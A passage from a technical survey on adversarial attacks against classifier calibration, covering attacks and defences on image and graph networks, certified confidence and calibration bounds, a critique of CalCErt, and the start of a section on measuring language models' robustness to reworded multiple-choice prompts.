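Obadinma and colleagues prove that maximum miscalibration can raise the expected calibration error (ECE) to at most 1 − *q*/*K*, where *q* is the accuracy. Each prediction has a gap between its confidence and its score, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaging within bins can cancel these gaps but never enlarge them, so the ECE can't exceed the average size of the gaps.

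The largest of *K* probabilities that sum to 1 is at least 1/*K*. A correct prediction therefore has a gap of at most 1 − 1/*K*, while a wrong prediction can have a gap of up to 1. Weighting these by their shares gives

$$\text{ECE} \le q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

For an accuracy of 0.881 and 100 classes, the ceiling is 0.991. With two classes and the same accuracy, it is 0.56, because the confidence can't fall below one half. An attack can approach the ceiling but not reach it, since all the classes tie at a confidence of exactly 1/*K*.

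Moving every confidence in the same direction produces a smaller ECE. If every confidence fell to 1/*K*, the ECE would be *q* − 1/*K*, or 0.871 here. If every confidence rose to 1, the ECE would equal the error rate, 0.119.

### Results on image networks

The main experiment used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with weights from ImageNet and further training on CIFAR-100. Obadinma and colleagues allowed an L-infinity change of 0.05, which is almost 13 brightness steps if it applies before the pixel values are normalised. They adapted Square Attack, which sees only the network's output, and ran it for up to 1,000 iterations on each of 500 test images. The figures are averages over three training runs:

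| Attack | ECE | Average confidence | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | – | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 74.3 | 42.7 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 72.9 | 41.5 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 68.9 | 42.7 |

Accuracy was 0.881 throughout. The overconfidence attack could raise the ECE only slightly, because this network was already overconfident and most of its answers were right. On a vision transformer with an accuracy of 0.935 and an average confidence of 0.882, the same attack lowered the ECE from 0.064 to 0.043 by correcting the network's underconfidence.

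The other attacks greatly worsened calibration, but the highest ECE, 0.606, is far below the ceiling of 0.991. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of iterations, but the attacks' objective probably explains more of it. The underconfidence search stops once the top two probabilities are within 0.01 of each other, which can happen when both are near 0.5. If every correct prediction ended at a confidence of 0.5 and every wrong one at 1, the ECE would be 0.56, close to the measured value. Running the search for longer wouldn't raise the ECE much, and in their tests it began to level off around 500 iterations.

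The experiment also shows how badly a search can underestimate the possible harm. A PGD version of the underconfidence attack, with full access to the same network and the same nominal budget, raised the ECE to only 0.213 because its search was weaker. PGD ran for ten steps, and its strongest updates tended to flip the label, so Obadinma and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.95 to discard most of each update. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects, PGD did slightly better than Square Attack (0.388 against 0.361). Running both and keeping the worse result for each image would be safer than relying on either alone.

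Larger networks were not consistently harder to miscalibrate, though attacking them tended to take more queries. Under the maximum-miscalibration attack, the ECE on CIFAR-100 reached 0.531 for ResNet-18, 0.539 for ResNet-152 and 0.531 for a large vision transformer. For Swin-Large, a more recent transformer design with an accuracy of 0.943, the ECE rose from 0.026 to 0.461. These designs all date from 2021 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current image models.

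The attack can also work on a network the attacker has never queried. Images that PGD had altered to lower a vision transformer's confidence also lowered ResNet-50's average confidence, from 0.916 to 0.729, and raised its ECE to 0.196.

### Lowering confidence and raising it

To compare the two directions fairly, Obadinma and colleagues took images with a confidence near 0.80 or 0.90 and counted the queries needed to move it by 0.10 each way. Lowering was always cheaper. On ResNet-50, however, much of the difference may come from the softmax function, which flattens out near 1. The log-odds of a confidence *p*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), undo this flattening:

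| Change in confidence | Mean queries, ResNet-50 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.70 | 6.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 9.8 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 to 0.80 | 8.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 to about 0.99 | 36.5 | 2.40 |

From a confidence of 0.80, raising the confidence takes 1.5 times as many queries as lowering it and requires 1.5 times the change in log-odds. From 0.90, it takes 4.3 times as many queries and requires 3.0 times the change in log-odds. Softmax therefore accounts for most of the asymmetry on this network.

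It doesn't account for the results on the vision transformer, where the search needed 20 queries to lower a confidence of 0.90 but 884 to raise it. Even then, the average confidence reached only 0.971.

### Defences

Obadinma and colleagues tested about a dozen defences against the maximum-miscalibration attack. The table shows the results for some of them on CIFAR-100, where the undefended ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.606 after the attack:

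| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Adversarial training with calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Best-ranked RobustBench network tested | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.248 |

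Temperature scaling fails because one constant for all images can't undo changes that differ from image to image. The three RobustBench networks, which have a different architecture, resisted the attack better but classified only 62% to 69% of images correctly. They were also badly calibrated before the attack.

Adversarial Attack on Attackers slightly alters the network's outputs so that query-based searches move in the wrong direction. This defence is suited to countering Square Attack, but a white-box attacker, who has the weights, could run the search on the original logits. The low ECE is therefore poor evidence of protection against such an attacker.

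Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for these attacks, moves every confidence into a narrow range near 1. It had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of six combinations of network and dataset, largely because of this narrow range. If the range covers the top three of 15 bins, every confidence is at least 0.8, so the confidence of a correct prediction is at most 0.2 below 1. But wrong predictions also get a confidence of at least 0.8, so a system that sends everything below 0.7 to a person would never send anything. Obadinma and colleagues point out that users can still review the lowest-ranked predictions, but this works only if the attack leaves the ranking intact, and it is designed to reverse it. An accurate classifier can therefore have a low ECE after compression scaling even if its confidence is useless for finding errors.

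Standard detectors of attacked images are also less reliable against these attacks, as a later section explains.

### Spreading the probability over more classes

Shrinking the gap between the top two classes is a poor way to minimise confidence. With three classes, the probabilities (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) have no gap, while (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) have a gap of 0.01 but a much lower confidence. Two later attacks aim to spread the probability evenly across the classes.

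Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, attacked graph neural networks, which classify each node in a network partly by its links to other nodes. In a fraud detector, the nodes might be bank accounts and the links transactions, and an attacker could add or remove links to one account. Dang and colleagues found that the gap objective often ended the attack early, because a single link could push the runner-up past the predicted class. They replaced it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal probabilities:

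$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log(K p_k)$$

Minimising this objective lowers high class probabilities and raises low ones. When the probabilities are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the gap objective favours raising the second, while the new objective favours lowering the first two. If the label flips anyway, the search switches to restoring it. The search also prioritises links that are unlikely to flip the label when changed, and follows several promising sets of changes at once.

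In a test with 100 attempts, the full method succeeded every time and lowered confidence by an average of 0.364. A gradient attack with the gap objective succeeded 76 times and lowered it by 0.285. Changing links at random also succeeded every time and lowered confidence by 0.237, about two-thirds of the full method's effect. Random changes to images are far less effective, as the linear example showed. Random link changes probably work better because a node has few links and each one matters a lot.

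The calibration errors were much smaller than on images. With temperature scaling on PubMed, a citation network of medical papers, the ECE was 0.074 with the gap objective and 0.135 with the full method. The ECE stayed below 0.17 across all datasets and calibration methods. The attacks often had little effect on a calibration method that adjusts link weights. On another citation network, its ECE was 0.028 under both attacks.

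Dang and colleagues miscount in their argument that more accurate networks are more vulnerable to overconfidence attacks. Their proof uses a calibration error averaged over classes. For each class, the definition calls for counting the images that belong to that class, but the proof counts correct predictions of other classes. With the right count, the error is 2(1 − *q*)/*K*, which falls as accuracy rises, as does the ordinary ECE of 1 − *q*. Their claim does hold for underconfidence attacks, where the ECE can reach *q* − 1/*K*.

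Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, look for images that a network classifies correctly with as little confidence as possible. They use PGD to minimise the cross-entropy for the correct class plus λ times the cross-entropy for equal probabilities. The sum is lowest when the correct class has a probability of

$$p_c = \frac{1 + \lambda/K}{1 + \lambda}$$

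With ten classes and λ = 5, this is 0.25, and each wrong class has 0.083. A larger λ lowers the confidence further but leaves a smaller gap between the top class and the others, so more labels flip by accident and accuracy falls. The attack can also correct a mistake. In one example, a network classified a mosque as a water tower with 67.2% confidence, then labeled the altered image correctly with 4.7% confidence.

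At a budget of 0.03, the attack pushed the average confidence of one network 0.69 below its accuracy. The altered images had almost no such effect on two other networks, unlike the images in the transfer test by Obadinma and colleagues.

Cheng, Modi and colleagues then trained networks on these images, alone or together with ordinary adversarial examples, and report that both versions resisted the attack better. They also found that two existing methods, which train a network to be less confident on altered images, made it more vulnerable to underconfidence. This is plausible, since lower confidence is what the attacker wants. But the paper is an unfinished draft, and its tables comparing the new attack with the gap objective are blank, so its evidence for the defence is preliminary.

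### Reporting the results

The adversarial confidence loss, which Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues proposed in 2018, is one way to summarise these searches. It applies several kinds of change to each image at a fixed budget, takes the largest drop in the network's output, and averages the drops over all images. Taking the largest drop across several kinds of change is sensible, but an average at one budget can hide a small group of very fragile images.

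A pair of curves gives a better summary. At each of several budgets, including zero, the tester searches for the lowest correct-answer margin of every image, allowing the label to change. One curve shows the mean of these margins, and the other the mean of the lowest tenth. Suppose 100 images start with a margin of 5, and an attack lowers the margin to 4.5 for 90 of them and to −1 for the other ten. The overall mean is still 3.95, but the mean of the lowest tenth is −1.

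The share of flipped labels belongs next to the curves, along with a check that the search has converged. The simplest check is to double both the number of steps and the number of restarts. These invented figures show what a report might contain:

| Budget | Mean margin | Mean of lowest tenth | Labels flipped | Change in mean margin after doubling the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0% | – |
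| 2/255 | 4.1 | −0.9 | 14% | −0.02 |
| 4/255 | 2.3 | −2.4 | 31% | −0.05 |
| 8/255 | −0.6 | −5.8 | 58% | −0.90 |

The results at 2/255 and 4/255 look stable. At 8/255, doubling the search lowered the mean margin by another 0.90, so the tester should keep extending the search before relying on that row. A search may also be too short if its final restart still finds lower margins for many images.

At each budget, one restart should begin from the worst image found at the next smaller budget. That image is within the larger budget too, so neither curve can rise. The tester should also run a gradient-free attack on a sample of images and, for comparison, apply a random change of the same size. If the gradient-free attack finds lower margins than PGD, the PGD search needs improvement.

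Measuring changes in confidence requires a separate search that keeps the predicted label fixed. For each budget, the tester can report the lowest and highest average confidence found, and the ECE before and after the maximum-miscalibration attack. The report should state the search objective, because an underconfidence curve that levels off near 0.5 may only show that the search stopped at a tie between two classes. Raw margins aren't comparable across networks, so comparisons should use the share of flipped labels, or probabilities after temperature scaling on clean images.

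## Proving limits on how far confidence can move

An attack shows that confidence can fall by at least a certain amount, while a certificate proves a limit on the fall for every change in a stated set. If an attack lowers a confidence from 0.90 to 0.70 and a certificate rules out anything below 0.55, the true minimum lies between 0.55 and 0.70. Certificates differ in which classifiers they cover, which changes they allow, and how much computation they need. The recent method CalCErt shows that a bound can look like a certificate without being one.

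### Lipschitz-margin certificates

The logits are Lipschitz with constant *L* if no change to the input moves them by more than *L* times its own length:

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x) \rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert x' - x \rVert_2$$

As the section on mild changes showed, a label can flip only if the logit margin *m* is at most √2 times the length of the logit displacement. An input change of L2 length ε displaces the logits by at most *L*ε, so the label cannot flip if

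$$m > \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$$

Every image therefore has a safe radius of *m*/(√2*L*). Kalita and Singh credit this certificate to Tsuzuku and colleagues, who published it in 2018. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change this radius, because the margin *m* and *L* grow by the same factor.

A similar argument limits the confidence. The log-odds of the predicted class are its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. A small change in the logits changes the log-odds by the change in the predicted class's logit minus a weighted average of the changes in the others. This difference is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logit vector, so the log-odds can move by at most √2*L*ε.

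In the three-class example, the margin is 1.0 and the confidence is 0.72, or log-odds of 0.95. If *L* is 2, the label cannot change within an L2 distance of 0.35. Within a distance of 0.1, the log-odds can move by at most 0.28, so the probability of the first class stays between 0.66 and 0.77.

It is hard to find an *L* that is both valid and small enough. The simplest method multiplies the spectral norms of the layers. A layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any change. The product is a valid constant for the usual activation functions, but it is probably too large, because the layers are unlikely to all stretch the same change by their maximum. If the method overestimates the stretching by a factor of 1.5 in each of 20 layers, the product is more than 3,000 times too large and the safe radius is too small by the same factor. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in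 *CalCErt*, note that tighter methods exist but are impractical for modern networks. Some developers instead train networks to have small constants, but this approach can't certify an existing network without changing it.

A loose constant *L* is still a problem when the certificate is expressed as a probability. Kalita and Singh consider a bound of 2*L*ε/*m*, capped at 1, on the chance of a flip, where *m* is the margin. This bound is 1, and therefore uninformative, whenever the margin is at most 2*L*ε, and the ordinary certificate already rules out a flip for any larger margin.

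### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant for the network, because it replaces the network with a different classifier, called the smoothed classifier. In the standard version, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network (the base classifier) on each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. If the image changes slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies largely overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much.

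*Robust and Accurate* (2022) sets out the procedure for one image:

1. Draw a few noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Draw a much larger new set of copies, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, calculate a lower confidence limit *p* on the probability that the base classifier votes for the candidate.
4. If *p* is 0.5 or less, abstain. Otherwise, certify the candidate within an L2 radius of

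$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The second set has to be new because the tester chose the candidate for doing well in the first one.

The formula comes from finding the most fragile base classifier that gives the candidate a vote share of *p*. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image a distance *r* towards that boundary, the candidate's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), which reaches one half when *r* equals *R*. With any other base classifier that starts from the same vote share, the candidate keeps at least this much, so the tester doesn't need to know how the network works internally.

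Suppose σ is 0.25 and the candidate wins about 99.1% of 100,000 votes. With an error probability of 0.001, the lower limit *p* is about 0.99, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, slightly more than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 in L2. In L-infinity, this radius covers a change of only 2.7 brightness steps to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, and less than half a step for a 224 × 224 colour image.

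Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower limit stays below 1 and the radius can't exceed about 0.95. A million unanimous votes would raise this maximum only to about 1.09. Increasing σ raises the maximum in proportion, but the base classifier then has to recognise noisier images, and it usually needs training on noisy images to do this well.

Assuming that the candidate's rivals share all the remaining votes is also wasteful when there are many classes. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security value of certificates, gives a more general formula that uses a separate upper limit *q* on the runner-up's share:

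$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right)$$

If *p* is 0.45 and *q* is 0.10, the procedure above abstains, but this formula gives a radius of 0.14 when σ is 0.25.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base network may still change its answer after a tiny change to the clean image, because the vote can stay the same even if the answers for a few noisy copies change. Certifying the vote and then deploying the base network to save time therefore gives no guarantee. Each certificate also has its own chance of being wrong, so with an error probability of 0.001, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be invalid on average.

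### Certifying the confidence

A large certified radius doesn't imply high confidence. If the base classifier gives a class a probability of 0.51 on every noisy copy of the input, that class wins all the votes, just as it would with 0.99. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, compared radius with confidence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found very little correlation. Many ImageNet photographs had low confidence but a large radius.

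Kumar and colleagues therefore average the probabilities from the noisy copies instead of counting votes. If a class has an average probability of $\bar p$, then after any change of L2 length up to *R* its new average $\bar p'$ satisfies

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \le \bar p' \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar p) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

If the average $\bar p$ is 0.90 and σ and *R* are both 0.25, the new average must lie between 0.61 and 0.99. In practice, the tester replaces $\bar p$ with its lower and upper confidence limits, which widens the range slightly.

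This bound uses only the average probability, so it must hold for the worst set of probabilities with that average. Suppose the base classifier gives the top class a probability of 0.55 on every noisy copy. A classifier that gave it a probability of 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest would have the same average, and an attacker could push that average below one half with a change of only about 0.03. Kumar and colleagues' second bound uses the whole distribution of probabilities, so it can rule out such a classifier. They describe the radius in this example as infinite, but that assumes the tester knows the distribution exactly. With 100,000 copies and an error probability of 0.001, their formula gives a radius of about 0.29, roughly ten times that of the first bound.

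The improvement requires no extra runs, since the network has already calculated the probabilities. But both bounds limit the average confidence under noise, not the confidence that the base network gives the clean image. Kumar and colleagues point out that a certified confidence may not match the chance that the prediction is right.

### Certified calibration

Limits on each image's confidence can be combined into a limit on calibration for a whole test set. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) do this in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* with two certificates for each image, one showing that the label can't change and one giving the lowest and highest possible confidence. Their attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network show why such a limit is needed. Perturbations of at most 2/255 in L-infinity norm raised the network's calibration error from 3.7%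 to 47.2% without changing any labels.

The simpler limit is for the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and a value of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Since the labels can't change, the worst case puts every correct prediction at its lowest possible confidence and every wrong prediction at its highest. If $c_n$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and the confidence can range from $l_n$ to $u_n$, the largest possible Brier score is

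$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[c_n(1 - l_n)^2 + (1 - c_n)u_n^2\right]$$

The expected calibration error is harder to bound than the Brier score because errors within a bin can cancel. For example, a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 might hold one correct and one wrong prediction, each with a certified confidence range from 0.65 to 0.75. The Brier score is highest when the correct prediction has confidence 0.65 and the wrong one has 0.75. These average 0.70 against an accuracy of 0.50, so the calibration error is 0.20. Raising both confidences to 0.75 gives a larger calibration error of 0.25.

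If the wrong prediction's confidence could reach 0.81, the prediction would move to the next bin. Its gap of 0.81 would then no longer partly cancel the correct prediction's gap of 0.35, and the calibration error would jump to 0.58. An exact solution must therefore choose both a confidence and a bin for every image.

Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with both continuous and whole-number variables. They search for its maximum with a method that splits the problem into simpler steps. The search takes minutes, and it found errors up to about 0.2 larger than two alternatives did. But it may miss the true maximum, so its result isn't a guaranteed upper limit. They therefore call the result the approximate certified calibration error.

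A tester can calculate a looser limit on the calibration error without the search. As with the ceiling on maximum miscalibration, the error can't exceed the average of each image's largest possible gap. When both ranges end at 0.75, that average is 0.55, more than twice the true maximum of 0.25. When the wrong prediction can reach 0.81, the average is 0.58, which equals the true maximum. A tester who needs a proven limit could report this average next to the approximate figure.

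The table shows Emde and colleagues' best results for smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers whose certified accuracy was within three percentage points of the highest they found. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier is right and its label provably can't change. The last three columns give the approximate certified calibration error after ordinary adversarial training, after further training on images altered to worsen the Brier score, and after further training on images altered to worsen the calibration error.

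| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Adversarial training | Brier-score attacks | Calibration-error attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 52.1% | 47.1% |

The new training helps at larger radii but makes little difference at smaller ones. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Emde and colleagues tried 16 settings of each method for every starting network. However, they report that additional ordinary training did not achieve the same calibration. On ImageNet, the improvement was only 1–2%.

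At the usual budget of 0.5, the best certified upper bound on calibration error is about 41%. An attacker may not be able to cause an error that large, because the confidence ranges may be wider than any real change could produce. The figures exclude every image whose label Emde and colleagues couldn't certify at that budget, and those images are probably the easiest to attack. A certified calibration error should therefore always appear with the share of images it covers.

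At a radius of 0.25, the certified Brier score about doubled for lightly smoothed classifiers but rose by less than 50% for heavily smoothed ones. The confidence bounds depend on *R*/σ, the ratio of the radius to the noise level, so more noise tightens them. More noise also makes the classifier less accurate at small radii.

### A conformal rule for mild changes

A tester who is worried about compression and slight blurring doesn't need a guarantee against every possible change. Kalita and Singh use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from a sample of similar cases. Their rule covers the six mild changes in the Decision Consistency Framework and works as follows:

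1. Take 1,000 calibration images from the same source as the images to be certified. They need no labels.
2. Apply the six changes to each image, find the longest logit displacement, and multiply it by √2. This is the image's scaled displacement.
3. Sort the 1,000 results. For an error level of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest, because 1,001 × 0.95 rounds up to 951.
4. Certify a new image if its logit margin is above the threshold.

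A certified image can flip only if its scaled displacement is at least as large as its margin, and therefore above the threshold. If the new image is a random draw from the same source, its scaled displacement is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 displacements. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the 50 largest, and the probability of that is just under 5%.

Kalita and Singh tested the rule in 84 runs with convolutional networks and vision transformers:

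| Error level | Images certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst run | Accuracy on certified images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

No run violated the guarantee at any level. The certified images were also classified correctly more often, as expected for images with large margins.

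The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the 5% limits the share of all images that are both certified and flipped, not the share of certified images that flip. At the 5% level, the rule certified 63.5% of images for transformers on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, but only 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Every certified CIFAR-10 image could flip without breaking the guarantee. The measured flip rates are much more reassuring.

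The same argument would support a less cautious rule. For each calibration image, the tester could record the logit margin if any of the six changes flips the label and zero otherwise, then again use the 951st smallest value as the threshold. The 5% guarantee would still hold, and the threshold could never be higher than Kalita and Singh's, because an image that flips has a margin no larger than its scaled displacement. If fewer than 50 calibration images flipped, the threshold would be zero and the rule would certify everything. But the rule would guarantee very little about any particular certified image.

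Kalita and Singh also used displacements from the calibration images to bound each image's chance of flipping under a given change. With a correction for sampling error, the bound averaged 0.235, and the observed flip rate did not exceed the bound in any of 5,040 groups of images. The bound was four to five times the observed rate, which makes it conservative but still informative.

All of these results depend on new images resembling the calibration images. When Kalita and Singh set the threshold on clean CIFAR-10 images and applied it to corrupted ones, it certified at most 0.8% of them. None of the certified predictions flipped, but the theory no longer guaranteed this. The rule also doesn't cover attackers, who can choose changes that move the logits much further than the six mild ones.

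The four kinds of bound therefore suit different purposes:

| Bound | What it limits | Changes covered | Main requirement | Network runs for a new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz margin | Label and confidence of the network itself | All changes up to a stated L2 size | A constant valid throughout that region | One, once the constant is known |
| Randomised smoothing | Label or average confidence of the smoothed classifier | All changes up to a stated L2 size | Random sampling, with a small chance of error | About 100,000 |
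| Certified calibration | Brier score or calibration error of the smoothed classifier over a test set | All changes up to a stated L2 size | Correct answers, and a certified label for every image included | About 100,000 |
| Conformal rule | Share of images that are certified and flip | Six mild changes | New images from the same source as the calibration images | One, after about 7,000 for calibration |

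### CalCErt

Fillioux and colleagues designed CalCErt to bound calibration without smoothing or retraining the network. It sorts images by confidence and gives each bin *k* an upper limit on its calibration error after any change of L2 length up to *R*:

$$\widehat{\text{Cal}}_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}} + L_k R$$

The first term is the gap between accuracy and confidence on clean images. The second comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error. Here $m_k$ is the number of images in the bin and α is 0.05. The third term is meant to limit how far the confidence can move. The method includes only images whose confidence is far enough from the edges of the bin to leave room for that movement.

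The third term's weakness is that $L_k$ isn't a Lipschitz constant. Fillioux and colleagues calculate the gradient of the confidence at each clean image and use the largest gradient norm in the bin. A Lipschitz constant has to bound the slope at every point within *R* of the image, and the slope can increase away from the image because of curvature or because softmax flattens out near 1.

Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 4 that falls at a constant rate of 30 per unit of L2 distance. Its confidence is 0.982, and the gradient of the confidence has a norm of 0.53. For the radius of 0.1 that Fillioux and colleagues use, the third term would allow a change of 0.053, but the margin can fall to 1 and the confidence to 0.73, a drop of 0.25. Using the largest gradient in the bin will often compensate for this, but is not guaranteed to. Fillioux and colleagues describe the gradient as a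 first-order approximation, yet they present the resulting bound as certified for every change within the radius.

The second term has a different problem. Hoeffding's inequality covers the difference in accuracy between a random sample and the population it came from, but not the accuracy lost when an attacker flips predicted labels. In a bin of 100 images, the term is 0.14, but if the network is right on 90 of them and an attack turns 40 of those answers into mistakes, accuracy falls by 0.40.

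With a true Lipschitz constant, this gap would close for bins above 0.5. Before the predicted label can change, another class must tie for the highest probability, which is then at most 0.5. So if the confidence provably stays above 0.5, the accuracy on those images can't change. The gap would remain for lower bins, and it remains for every bin when only the gradient at a point is known.

In their experiments, Fillioux and colleagues also used the same sampling term for every bin because some bins held very few images. The term should be 0.30 for a bin of 20 images but only 0.04 for a bin of 1,000, so one value can't suit both.

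They tested the method on 11 sets of medical images with random noise and four attacks, including the fast gradient sign method and PGD. On the eight sets where the training and test images were similar, the measured calibration error stayed below the limit in 90% to 99% of bins. Under the fast gradient sign method and PGD, 9% to 10% of bins exceeded the limit for the two smaller vision transformers, although α was 0.05. Sampling error in the test bins may explain part of this excess. But these attacks are designed to change labels, and an attack designed to damage calibration might exceed the limit in more bins.

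The high coverage is also less impressive because the limits are loose. For those two transformers, the average distance between the limit and the measured calibration error was between 0.32 and 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two comparison methods covered fewer than half of the bins, but they used the calibration error measured on altered validation images as the limit, with no allowance for sampling error. New data should exceed such a limit about half the time.

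Coverage was much lower on three sets of organ scans whose test images differed from the training images. Fillioux and colleagues report that it was often at least 60% for the transformers and reached 93%. For ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, it ranged from 23% to 57%. The 23% was under PGD, where measuring calibration on attacked validation images gave 27% coverage.

CalCErt is still useful as a quick estimate. It needs only one gradient per image and works with any differentiable network, so a tester can use it to find the confidence ranges that seem most sensitive and attack those first. If an attack pushes the calibration error above the estimate, the tester should report the attack's result instead. Turning the estimate into a certificate would require a Lipschitz constant valid throughout the radius, an allowance for labels that might flip, and a sampling term suited to each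 bin.

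## Language models: changing the prompt

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, so even the smallest edit to a prompt replaces, adds or removes at least one whole token. A pixel, by contrast, can change by a fraction of a brightness step. The norms used for images therefore don't apply directly to prompts, and neither do the certificates based on them. The tester has to decide which edits count as small and check that each one leaves the correct answer unchanged.

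### Edits that keep the correct answer

The number of edited characters is a poor indicator of whether the meaning has changed. Adding two letters to "Which of these contracts is legal?" changes "legal" to "illegal" and reverses the question. "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" and "What is the Eiffel Tower's height?" share few words but have the same answer. The perturbation budget for text is therefore usually a rule, such as at most three synonym substitutions or one typo in every ten words.

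Many researchers add an automatic check that an edit preserves the text's meaning. A separate model converts the original and edited texts into vectors, and the tester discards the edit if the vectors are not similar enough. This check can miss a change of meaning. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, required a similarity of at least 0.84, a common threshold. In one of their examples, two substitutions change a film review's "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women", and the model's classification changes from positive to negative. But "refreshingly" carried much of the praise, and the new phrase is barely English. A person might also call the edited review negative, so the changed classification is weak evidence of a mistake.

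In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked their edits more carefully. They accepted an edit only if it kept the expected answer and all the information needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 samples for each combination of edit and benchmark. For the riskiest edits, such as typos and deleted function words, three expert annotators also labelled 35 samples per combination. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

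That rate is good enough for measuring an average, but not for a worst-case search. If 0.2% of edits spoil the question, a search over 1,000 edits will include about two spoiled versions, and these are among the most likely to produce the lowest margin. A person should read the worst edit found for each question, or at least for a random sample of questions.

### Scoring a multiple-choice question

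Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case because the model chooses from a short list, as an image classifier does. If the model's token probabilities are available, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Label the options A to D and end the prompt where the model would write the letter.
2. Read the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) of each letter. If the vocabulary has separate tokens for a letter with and without a space before it, add their probabilities together.
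3. Record the total probability of the four letters, then divide each letter's probability by this total so that they sum to 1.
4. Calculate the correct-answer margin from the log-probabilities.
5. Repeat these steps for a fixed set of checked rewordings, with the options in several orders each time.
6. Report the mean margin, the worst margin and the share of label flips.

Step 3 doesn't affect the margin, because it adds the same constant to every log-probability. The letters' total probability is still worth recording. If it falls from 0.96 to 0.10, most of the model's probability is now on outputs other than a letter, and the renormalised confidence describes only a small part of its output. Renormalising also gives probabilities that sum to 1 even when every option is wrong. In *Quantifying confidence shifts in a BERT-based question answering system*, Shen and Kejriwal (2023) tested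 an older language model on questions without a correct option. Its confidence was very different from what they expected of a model that treats all wrong options alike.

Suppose the first of four options is correct and the tester rewords the question:

| Quantity | Original wording | Reworded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | (−0.6, −1.2, −2.5, −3.5) | (−1.0, −0.8, −2.6, −3.4) | (−0.4, +0.4, −0.1, +0.1) |
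| Total probability of the letters | 0.96 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Top confidence | 0.57 | 0.49 | −0.08 |
| Correct answer's probability | 0.57 | 0.40 | −0.17 |
| Correct-answer margin | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The model's top answer is now the second option, but top confidence has fallen by only 0.08. As with images, someone who tracked only top confidence would miss the change of answer.

The worst margin in step 6 tends to fall as the tester tries more versions of the prompt, so two models' worst margins are comparable only if both models receive the same versions.

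### Option letters and their order

A model may favour one letter regardless of which answer stands beside it. Suppose that the label A raises an option's log-probability by 0.5 relative to the other labels. In the example, the correct option had this advantage, so its margin of 0.6 would have been only 0.1 without it. Rotating the options through the four positions exposes the bias:

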